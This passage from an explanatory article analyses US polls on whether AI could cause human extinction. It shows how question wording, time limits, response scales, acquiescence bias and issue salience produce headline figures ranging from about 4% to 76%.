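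This problem inflates uncommon answers most, and the responses to the list of threats hint at it. Under-30s were more concerned than older people about AI, and by about the same margin about aliens and asteroids, but not about nuclear weapons or world war, which worry most people. The same pattern would appear if young people were sincerely more anxious about unusual dangers. The August 2025 survey limited respondents to three choices, so nobody could agree with everything, and 21% of under-30s still picked AI, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. But 6% of under-30s picked a zombie apocalypse, compared with none of the oldest group.

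A telephone poll showed the opposite age pattern. In January 2023, interviewers for Monmouth University (2023) called a random sample of 805 adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Among those aged 18 to 34, 46% were at least somewhat worried, compared with 61% of those 55 and over. The groups were small, and the 15-point gap is only slightly larger than chance would explain. The question and age bands also differed from YouGov's, and some people may be less willing to admit such a worry to a stranger. Even so, if young Americans really were twice as worried as older ones, a random sample should have shown some sign of it.

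## Rethink Priorities, April 2023: lower figures from dated questions and graded scales

On April 14, 2023, eleven days after YouGov first asked about extinction, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults online. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) call the poll a conceptual replication, meaning that they tested whether YouGov's findings would hold up when they asked about the same ideas with their own questions. Support for pausing AI development held up fairly well, but the figures on extinction were far below the 46% who had told YouGov they were concerned.

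Elsey and Moss asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and then in the next 50. The answers ranged from "not at all likely" through "slightly likely" and "moderately likely" to stronger options. They also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society. Respondents then picked from a list the one cause they thought most likely to lead to human extinction.

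| Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction in the next 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| AI causes extinction in the next 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Worry about AI in daily life | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| Most likely cause of extinction | AI | 4% |

### The sample

The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and received £0.75 for about five minutes' work. The invitation described only "a survey about current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no extra reason to sign up. Everyone in the final sample had passed two attention checks.

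Elsey and Moss then adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from characteristics such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. They applied it to every combination of those characteristics and averaged the predictions, weighting each by the number of US adults with that combination. As an invented example, if the model predicts 14% for a group that makes up 30% of adults and 7% for everyone else, the national estimate is 9.1% (0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 7).

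The model produces a separate range for each estimate, so no single margin of error applies to all of them. The range for the 9% figure reaches just above 10%. Elsey and Moss also checked whether concern about AI varied with time spent online, which the model left out, and found that infrequent internet users were, if anything, slightly more concerned.

YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the type of sample is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pollster bias is also an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda, but a group that wanted to make the public look alarmed would be unlikely to choose these questions.

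### A time limit and a "slightly likely" option

Asking about likelihood instead of concern explains very little of the gap. In YouGov's second April poll, 17% thought AI was very likely to end humanity and 27% thought it somewhat likely. The total, 44%, was only two points below the share who were concerned. Most of the drop from 44% to 22%, and then to 9%, must have come from the time horizon and the response scale.

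The effect of the horizon is easiest to see between the two Rethink Priorities figures, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Shortening the period from 50 years to 10 cut the figure by 13 points. There is nothing inconsistent about this. Suppose someone thinks the risk is the same every year and adds up to 10% over 50 years. The risk over 10 years is then

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(10/50) = 0.021, or about 2%.

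This person could reasonably call 10% "moderately likely" and 2% "slightly likely". Someone who expects the danger to grow as AI improves would assign even less of the risk to the first decade. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, as Elsey and Moss point out.

The 13-point difference may slightly overstate the effect. People asked about two periods in a row can see that the researchers are interested in how the answers differ, and some may raise their second answer for that reason. Asking each half of a randomly split sample about only one period would have avoided this.

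The polls also differed in how they counted people who saw a small risk. YouGov counted everyone who answered at least "somewhat likely", which could include people who saw a small but real chance. On the Rethink Priorities scale, those people could choose "slightly likely", which was below the cutoff. Rethink Priorities later reported that 66% had chosen "not at all likely" in April, apparently for the ten-year version. Since 9% chose "moderately likely" or above, roughly a quarter must have chosen "slightly likely". Counting them would raise the 9% to about 34%.

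A graded scale doesn't lower every figure, however. When asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people, 67% of respondents said at least moderately likely, and more than 40% said highly likely or more. Public First's 63% in 2026 also counts answers from "moderate" upward, but its question apparently had no time limit and perhaps no plain "small risk" option, so it can't be compared with the 9% or the 22%.

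People might also hide their real view for fear of looking unhinged or naive. Because they may be more candid about others than about themselves, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who held the view. Some respondents may have understated their own belief, or people may just overestimate how many others are alarmed. Even 18% is well under half of YouGov's figure.

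### Worry in daily life

The worry question covered much more than extinction, so respondents could also report fear of losing a job to AI or weariness with fake pictures online. That breadth alone should have made the figure higher than YouGov's 46%, yet only 28% worried a fair amount or more. The phrase "in their daily lives" probably explains much of the difference, since respondents were being asked about regular worry rather than how they felt when a pollster raised the subject.

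Here too, the result depends on where the scale is split. The rows below for "a lot or more" and "only a little" are calculated from the other published figures.

| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A lot or more | about 7% | 7% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 28% |
| Only a little | about 45% | 73% |
| Not at all | 27% | 100% |

Elsey and Moss reported that 72% worried little or not at all. The same results could have supported a more alarming headline, that 73% of Americans worry about AI, because both figures include the 45% who worried only a little. On YouGov's scale, those people would have had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned", and some would surely have been counted in the combined figure for concern.

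Respondents' worry was more closely linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting AI to wipe out humanity within 50 years. Elsey and Moss suggest that job losses are easier to picture than human extinction, and that people may feel they can do something about them.

### The dispute over "how concerned"

Elsey and Moss chose these questions because they thought YouGov's wording, "how concerned, if at all", was ambiguous. Respondents could take it as asking how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture of these. Readers who learn that a large share of the public is "very concerned" about AI ending humanity may then picture millions of actively anxious people, but answers to the worry question suggest that there are far fewer.

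The objection is a good one for surveys of what people expect or how they feel from day to day, but weaker for surveys of whether they want something done. Most homeowners do not worry about fire daily and think one unlikely this year, but they still buy insurance because the loss would be ruinous. They would look indifferent on both of the Rethink Priorities measures, but in answer to a concern question they could say that a small risk matters. People deciding whether to support precautions ought to consider roughly the mixture of probability and severity that Elsey and Moss dislike.

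Low daily worry is also hard to interpret by itself. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that they had no comparison with other issues, and most Americans might well say they worry little about nuclear war in their daily lives. YouGov, by contrast, asked about nine threats in the same words and found less concern about AI than about nuclear weapons, but more than about asteroids.

Respondents still distinguished between likelihood and concern despite the ambiguity. More people in YouGov's poll thought an act of God likely to end humanity than were concerned about it. A concern question can still be useful as long as nobody reports the result as a forecast, and pollsters can repeat it to track change even if its meaning is a little vague. But although the concern and likelihood questions produced almost the same total for AI in April 2023, they may not in another poll.

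### One choice among several causes

The lowest figure comes from the question that allowed only one answer, on which 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid and 8% a pandemic. This measures which cause people put first, but almost nothing about how large they think each risk is. If every American put the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war and 19% from AI, nobody would choose AI. In reply to a reader's comment, Rethink Priorities accepted that many people might have AI as their second choice, which the poll could not detect.

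Limiting how many causes people can pick also makes each cause's share depend on the others. About 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans picked AI. The difference may not mean Republicans feared AI more, because Democrats were far more likely to use up their choices on climate change.

YouGov's August 2025 question allowed up to three choices. AI got 16% and nuclear war 55%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. AI's rise from 4% to 16% is not evidence of growing alarm, because the earlier question allowed only one choice. The party pattern was similar, with 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans choosing AI. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of the Public First result, in which Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk. Much of the reversal is probably due to climate change, which took up one of the three choices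 for 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans.

But the three-choice limit doesn't fully explain AI's low score in 2025. The shares for all the causes add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents said they didn't know, so those who answered picked about 2.3 causes each. At least a third of them must therefore have picked fewer than three. Some respondents used all three choices on other causes, but many could have added AI without dropping another cause and did not.

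Even fewer people name AI when they aren't given a list. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% named AI. The year before, 17% of Britons picked AI from a list in a YouGov poll. The share naming climate change was higher without a list (58%) than with one (38%), partly because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers. Some people may find AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, while others may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. In an earlier open-ended survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats, about 7% of American respondents named AI.

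### Percentages and odds

Pollsters could avoid words like "moderately" and "concerned" by asking for a number, as Rethink Priorities did in its June 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%. The mean was 26%, because a minority gave very high numbers, and the most common answer was around 1%. Only 13% said there was no chance. A journalist could use the same answers to report that the typical American puts the risk at 1%, 15% or 26%.

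These numbers are hard to reconcile with the April result, when two-thirds called extinction "not at all likely". The longer period must explain some of the difference. But many people probably call a chance of a few percent "not at all likely", or say a few percent when they mean "hardly any chance". An experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the second habit is common.

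*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction) debated long-run threats to humanity. Alongside the tournament, the team asked 912 college graduates, recruited through Prolific, about the same risks for comparison. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5%.

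The team then went back to the same people with ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
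| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

The team changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Format alone has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". It also suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and many will put 1% instead.

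The examples probably mattered more. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a further test in which the team removed the least probable examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still available. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. A person who means "very low" could answer 1% on a percentage scale, or 1 in 30 million after reading an example about a newborn becoming president.

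Officials can have the same difficulty. Karger recalls a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and, when pressed, put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

The odds may be no closer than the percentages to what people believe, since the examples may have pulled the answers down as much as the percentage scale had pushed them up. But the median answer for AI changed by a factor of 600,000 with the answer format, so it is not a settled estimate, and no poll should be read as showing that Americans put the risk of extinction at 2%, 15% or 1 in 30 million. Comparisons within one format are safer. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in percentages and half of it in odds, so respondents' view of how AI compared with the total risk barely changed.

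## Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023: 61% say AI threatens humanity's future

In a poll commissioned by Reuters, Ipsos (2023) asked 4,415 US adults whether they agreed that the "uncontrollable effects" of AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". Of those surveyed, 61% agreed. The poll ran online from May 9 to 15, 2023, five weeks after YouGov first asked about extinction.

| Group | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know |
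|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 26% | 35% | 15% | 7% | 17% |
| Democrats | 25% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 14% |
| Republicans | 29% | 39% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| Independents | 24% | 35% | 12% | 7% | 22% |

The scale has two agree and two disagree answers, so it lacks the imbalance that may have raised Public First's 63%. The result still depends on which answers count as agreement, because only 26% agreed strongly. Excluding people who did not know would raise agreement to 73% (61 divided by 83).

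Ipsos found its respondents through its own online panel, other companies' panels and "river" sampling, which means inviting people while they are visiting other websites. Because this is not a random sample, Ipsos reports a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of error. It gives two versions, 1.8 points and an "adjusted" 3.3. The larger one looks like a mistake. The simple formula gives 1.5 points for 4,415 people, and multiplying that by the square root of the reported design effect (also 1.5) already gives 1.8. Adding 1.5 to 1.8 gives 3.3.

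### From "may risk" to "existential threat"

Journalists made the statement stronger when they reported it. The first sentence of Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) is close to the original, saying that AI "could put the future of humanity at risk". The headline drops "could", and a later line says 61% believe AI could threaten civilization, a word Ipsos did not use. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) presents AI as a threat to human civilization, without the "could". Business Insider reported that 61% believe AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", and TechSpot reported the 61% as "over two-thirds". Even a fairly careful summary quoted by AI Impacts changed Ipsos's "may risk" to "would risk".

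Some of these versions also describe a different outcome. A collapse of civilization could leave many survivors, while an existential threat usually means extinction or something comparable. Ipsos's phrase, "the future of humankind", covers both, and a respondent might also have imagined people surviving but no longer being in charge.

In March 2023, Public First asked about seven dangers over the next 50 years, and 28% thought there was a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilization. That is less than half the 61% in the Ipsos poll only two months later.

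### The pull of "agree"

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is read out, probably raised the 61% as well. Agreeing is easy and polite, and a respondent with no opinion may assume that a pollster would only read out a reasonable statement. Researchers usually measure the effect by giving the statement to one group and its opposite to another. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes a classic experiment from the 1970s in which they asked Americans about the causes of crime and lawlessness.

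| What the group was asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: individuals are more to blame than social conditions | 60% agreed |
| Agree or disagree: social conditions are more to blame than individuals | 57% agreed |
| Which is more to blame, individuals or social conditions? | 46% chose individuals |

A majority thus agreed with each of two contradictory statements. The share blaming individuals was 14 points lower when respondents had to choose between the statements than when they were only asked whether they agreed.

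More recent work has found the same problem in online surveys. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly assigned people to opposite versions of yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence makes false beliefs look more common than they are. Some acquiescence comes from people who aren't reading the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced one puzzling result about acquiescence to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and attention checks did not fully remove them. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that trap questions and automated screening improved data quality only somewhat.

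Ipsos did not test a reversed version of its AI statement, but it did put two nearly opposite statements about the federal debt ceiling to the same 4,415 people. 51% agreed that Congress should refuse to raise the ceiling without a deal to cut spending substantially, and 49% agreed that Congress should raise it without conditions. Among Republicans, 69% agreed with the first and 39% with the second, which adds up to 108%, so at least 8% of Republicans agreed with both. By the same arithmetic, at least 10% of Democrats did too. The true shares are probably higher.

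Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with each of the poll's 16 statements, and more agreed than disagreed with 14 of them. One of the 14 was that the debt ceiling is unconstitutional, a legal question on which few people are likely to have had a view. But more people disagreed (47%) than agreed (29%) that fears about the debt ceiling were overblown.

It is harder to say how much acquiescence raised the AI figure. If a tenth of the sample agreed regardless of content, removing them would lower 61% to 57% (51 divided by 90). An effect as large as the one in the crime experiment would lower it to 47%. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll, which AI Impacts dates to a week later, provides a rough check because it offered two opposing views. It found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would benefit humanity, a lead of 23 points for the worried side, compared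 with 39 in the Ipsos poll. The check is only rough because "a danger to humanity" is a vaguer outcome.

Pollsters can avoid the problem by rewriting the answers so that they describe the opinion directly. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) describes this as a common proposal and reports that the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, has adopted it. Instead of asking whether people agree that AI is risky, a pollster would ask how large the risk is, as Public First did in 2026. That removes "agree" from the answers, but it makes the choice of risk words more important.

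### What "could" and "risk" allow

Anyone who thinks the chance is above zero can agree that AI *could* destroy humanity. Ipsos's statement is even easier to accept because it contains three qualifiers: the effects *could* be so harmful that AI *may* *risk* humankind's future. Suppose a respondent sees a one in ten chance that AI's effects will be extremely harmful, and a one in ten chance that harm on that scale would destroy humankind's future. The overall chance is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but this respondent can still reasonably agree with the statement, as can someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

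If people take the words literally, disagreeing is a stronger claim than agreeing, since it means that AI could not threaten humanity's future. Only 22% disagreed, and 7% did so strongly. This is fairly close to the 13% who told Rethink Priorities the next month that there was no chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The poll may be better evidence that few Americans rule out the danger than that most expect it.

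Many people probably agreed with Ipsos's statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, at least any time soon. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 66% said extinction was "not at all likely", apparently referring to the next ten years. If the two samples had similar views, at least 27% (66 + 61 − 100) would have given both answers, which are compatible.

Only 52% agreed with another statement in the Ipsos poll, that AI "is bad for humanity". At least 9% of respondents therefore agreed that AI might endanger humankind's future but not that it is bad for humanity. They may have seen AI as a valuable technology with a small chance of disaster. Ipsos's first AI statement, that the technology will have unpredictable consequences beyond human control, got 67% agreement. If Ipsos asked the questions in the order it lists them, respondents who had just agreed with that statement would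 have found the words "uncontrollable effects" familiar.

Offering two opposing views does not help if one of them is very easy to agree with. In July 2023, the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll had voters choose between the views that AI can be dangerous and that the fears are overblown, and 74% chose the first. Voters could choose it without thinking that AI threatens humanity's future.

### The AI Policy Institute's 76%

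The word "could" can also be added when a poll's results are reported. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 76% of voters believe AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". YouGov conducted the poll for the institute, interviewing 1,001 voters online from July 18 to 21, 2023. But the 76% comes from the question about how concerned voters were, not what they believed, and it includes the 33% who were only "somewhat concerned". The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* was closer to the question when it reported that 76% had "expressed worry".

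A respondent who thinks AI could threaten humanity, but only in the distant future, might agree with Ipsos's statement and still tell YouGov that they were not at all concerned. The 15-point gap between 61% and 76% is therefore not proof that concern grew between May and July, especially since the July poll covered only voters and used a lopsided scale.

The institute handled a likelihood question in much the same way. Its release reports that 86% believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, though the summary at the top gives 83%. AI Impacts lists the answers as 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. Without the "somewhat likely" answers, the figure would be 53%.

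The institute describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, and argues that the field needs an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion". As YouGov's client, it therefore had a stake in which figures led the release and how the release described them. Its aims are no reason to think YouGov's interviews were faulty, and it published the full results.

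### Harm without safeguards

A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, asked how likely advanced AI is to harm humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of adults see at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" under that condition. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the survey, instead emphasizes that half thought this very likely. Respondents rated the likelihood from 0 to 100, and the two summaries differ mainly in where they divide that scale. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel from September 29 to October 5, 2025, and reports a margin of error of 2.2 points.

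The condition makes a high answer easy to give. Most people would also expect significant harm from airliners built without proper safeguards, and they still fly. To get from this answer to a forecast, we would need two more numbers from each respondent:

chance of harm = (chance without safeguards × chance that safeguards are missing) + (chance with safeguards × chance that they are in place)

A respondent might see an 80% chance of harm without safeguards and a 10% chance with them. If they think there is a 50% chance that companies will leave the safeguards out, their overall estimate of harm is 45% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). If they put that chance at 20%, their overall estimate falls to 24%. They would be among the two-thirds in either case. However, the condition was realistic to many respondents, since around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards.

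"Significant harm to humanity" also includes harms short of extinction, such as mass unemployment. The survey asked about extinction separately, as one of six risks that might be reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called it a good reason while 23% called it a bad one. We can't infer much from these figures about how likely people thought extinction was, because even a small chance of it could be a good reason to hold back. Between 61% and 66% also called each of the other five risks a good reason. Before answering, respondents had read that critics warn of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI and that proponents expect enormous benefits.

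### 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2026

Comparing Ipsos's 61% with Public First's 63% does not establish whether concern rose slightly or barely changed over the three years.

The first one fails even if we pretend that the questions were identical. The margin of error on a difference combines the margins of the two polls:

√( 1.8² + 2.2² ) = 2.8

Allowing for weighting in the Public First poll raises the margin of error to a little over 3 points, which would make the data compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5.

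The questions were different, so the second conclusion fails too. Someone who thought there was a small but real chance that AI would destroy humanity could agree with Ipsos in 2023 and be counted in the 61%. In 2026 the natural answer for that person was "very small", which Public First did not count in its 63%. On that reasoning, the 2026 question was harder to say yes to, and concern could have risen a lot even though the results were similar. But the 2026 scale may also have pushed people with no firm view towards "moderate", which could have raised the figure without any change in opinion, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

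Public First interviewed people during a week of alarming news about AI. Ipsos, by contrast, finished interviewing the day before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress about AI's potential misuse, and two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The gap between the parties' voters also reversed. In 2023, 70% of Trump's 2020 voters agreed with Ipsos's statement, compared with 60% of Biden's. In 2026, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's. Comparing gaps is somewhat safer than comparing totals, because any wording effect that is the same for both groups cancels out. But the wording may have affected the groups differently. Researchers have often found that people with less education are more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content, and Trump's voters were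 less likely than Biden's to have a college degree, so the agree-disagree format may have widened the gap in 2023. When the AI Policy Institute asked about concern in July 2023, it found almost no gap, with 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats concerned.

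## Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, and The Argument, June 2026: 53% and 27% call it likely

In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll from October 2025, 53% of US adults thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity. About seven months later, the online magazine The Argument polled registered voters on nearly the same subject, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

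| | Yahoo/YouGov | The Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 23–27, 2025 | May 29–June 3, 2026 |
| Sample | 1,770 US adults | 3,008 registered voters |
| Outcome | "AI will destroy humanity" | Humanity goes extinct because of AI (paraphrase) |
| Time horizon | "at some point in the future" | Not in the public account |
| Answers | Very, somewhat, not very, not at all likely | Not in the public account |
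| Called it likely | 53% | 27% |

The Argument reserves its full tables for paying subscribers, so its side of this comparison relies on a paraphrase. Chance can't plausibly explain the 26-point gap, since the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 4 points. Yahoo/YouGov's own stated margin is 3.1 points.

### What could halve the figure

The difference in the populations sampled explains none of the gap. Among registered voters in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, the same share as in the full sample.

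YouGov's question had no "not sure" option, which probably explains some of the gap. Respondents could choose from two likely and two unlikely answers, and almost all of them picked one. The two previous questions, on whether AI would be good or bad for respondents' own lives and for humanity, included "not sure", which 17% and 13% chose. If 17% would also have chosen it on the destruction question, and their answers without it were split like everyone else's, the option would have lowered the 53% to 44% (0.53 × 0.83). If they had all picked "somewhat likely" without it, the option would have lowered the figure to 36%, still well above 27%.

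The Argument may have offered a "not sure" option on this question. Its *Americans want artisanal code* reports that voters in the same poll split 44% to 41% on banning the use of AI to replace software engineers and 44% to 44% on a similar ban in manufacturing, which leaves 15% and 12% on neither side. This is only a hint, because a pollster can offer "not sure" on one question and omit it from the next.

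The word "destroy" covers more than extinction. In Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), the columnist Jerry Hildenbrand mostly agrees with the majority's answers. The column mentions extinction, but mainly describes AI helping scammers and propagandists until society becomes a "dystopian nightmare". Someone who expects that future could call it the destruction of humanity and still think extinction is unlikely.

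We can only guess how much this matters. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a stricter outcome, the end of the human race, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it. If opinion hadn't changed much by 2026, the stricter wording can't account for most of the drop from 53% to 27%.

The time horizon could explain more of the difference, since "at some point in the future" sets no limit and questions with a time limit usually produce lower figures. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within a thousand years, but only 18% thought so for the next ten. If The Argument asked about a fixed period, that alone could have halved the figure.

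The answer options could have had a similar effect. Someone who puts the chance at 20% or 30% could easily call that "somewhat likely", but would probably say "unlikely" if the only choices were "likely" and "unlikely". In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 20% chose "very likely" and 34% chose "somewhat likely" (the two add up to 53% before rounding). The Argument's 27% is between 20% and 53%, about where a plain "likely" might fall. A middle answer such as "neither likely nor unlikely" would also have drawn people away from "somewhat likely".

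Earlier questions may have pushed the Yahoo/YouGov figure up. Respondents had already answered up to 22 questions about AI, covering fake content, addiction to chatbots and romance with them. The last of these was about AI's effect on humanity, which 47% expected to be mostly negative and 10% mostly positive. A list of five predictions followed. At least in the published order, AI destroying humanity came last, right after AI escaping human control. The questions that came before The Argument's are unknown.

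Opinion could also have changed between the two polls, but a fall by half in seven months would be extraordinary. Of these explanations, only the missing "not sure" option has direct support in the published tables, and it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. My best guess is that The Argument asked about a shorter period or used a stronger word than "somewhat". It could settle the matter by publishing its question.

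### Five predictions, five majorities

Most respondents in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought all five predictions on the list were likely, although some of them seem to conflict.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
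| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

Because the two shares add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have thought both that AI will never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that it will destroy humanity (53%). The overlap would be that small only if nobody called both predictions unlikely. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 32% (0.61 × 0.53).

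These answers are compatible because an AI could be deadly without being clever, even though in many stories AI destroys humanity by outsmarting it. People might use an AI of modest ability to design a disease, or put one in charge of nuclear weapons. Android Central's columnist holds a version of both views, insisting that "machinery is not intelligent" while fearing what people will do with it.

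Respondents could consistently call both predictions likely even if one ruled out the other. Someone who saw a 50% chance that AI never surpasses human intelligence and a 40% chance that it does and then destroys humanity could reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely". The two answers would contradict each other only if "likely" meant a chance of more than 50%, and the survey didn't define it that way.

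Other pairs of answers are harder to reconcile. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% thought both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become "so intellectually advanced" that humans can't control it. The second prediction gives AI's intellect as the reason for the loss of control, although people can also lose control of things less intelligent than themselves.

In the question just before the list, 47% said AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, yet 53% then said it was likely to destroy humanity. So at least 6% of respondents, about one in nine of those who called destruction likely, did so without expecting a mostly negative effect. Some may have been weighing a large chance of disaster against a large chance of cures and abundance. Others probably weren't thinking about their earlier answer.

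"Somewhat likely" was the most common answer to every prediction, hopeful or frightening. This resembles acquiescence, even though respondents were rating likelihood rather than agreeing with a statement. A person with no firm view can choose "somewhat likely" every time. But respondents didn't answer entirely mechanically, since destruction scored 7 to 11 points lower than the other four predictions.

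### Who thought destruction likely

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect destruction (57% to 48%) and to call it very likely (27% to 15%). People who voted for Trump in 2024 were also more likely to expect it than Harris voters (55% to 50%), but that difference could be due to chance. In the Public First poll of September 2026, Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters, but the questions differed.

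Age made less difference than in YouGov's April 2023 polling, when adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In October 2025, 45% of the youngest group and 47% of the oldest thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, compared with 58% to 59% of the age groups in between. The 2023 question measured concern, not likelihood, so both patterns could be accurate. YouGov's stricter checks on young respondents may also have removed some insincere answers.

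### Likely extinction, low priority

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Pollsters often measure it by asking respondents to choose their most important issues, because someone who says a danger is serious may still vote based on something else. The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, and Jain reports that only 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table below are calculated by subtraction.

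| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | about 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not call extinction likely | about 4% | about 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely (25 of the 27 points) left AI out of their top two. About a third of the voters who chose AI thought it likely to cause extinction (2 of 6), compared with 27% of everyone else (25 of 94). Because of rounding, the true figure for those who chose AI could be from about 15% to 55%, so it may not have differed from the rest. Many of them evidently had something other than extinction in mind, such as jobs.

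The article's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Because voters could choose only two issues, one who ranks AI third looks the same as one who ranks it last. Everyday costs compete strongly for those two choices. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 71% of adults were concerned about affording groceries. A voter who thinks extinction is likely but centuries away, or who doubts that any politician could prevent it, also has little reason to choose AI over rent.

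Gizmodo reports on another 2026 poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other, which suggests that its salience is low but rising. Some concern about AI may also be counted under other issues. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music" in American politics in 2026, adding to people's worries about the economy. A voter angry about electricity prices, which rose 6.9% in 2025 partly because data centers need so much power, would probably choose the cost of living as a top issue. The 6% therefore understates how much AI affects what voters care about, but this is not evidence of hidden concern about extinction.

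### A remote danger or a lightly held answer

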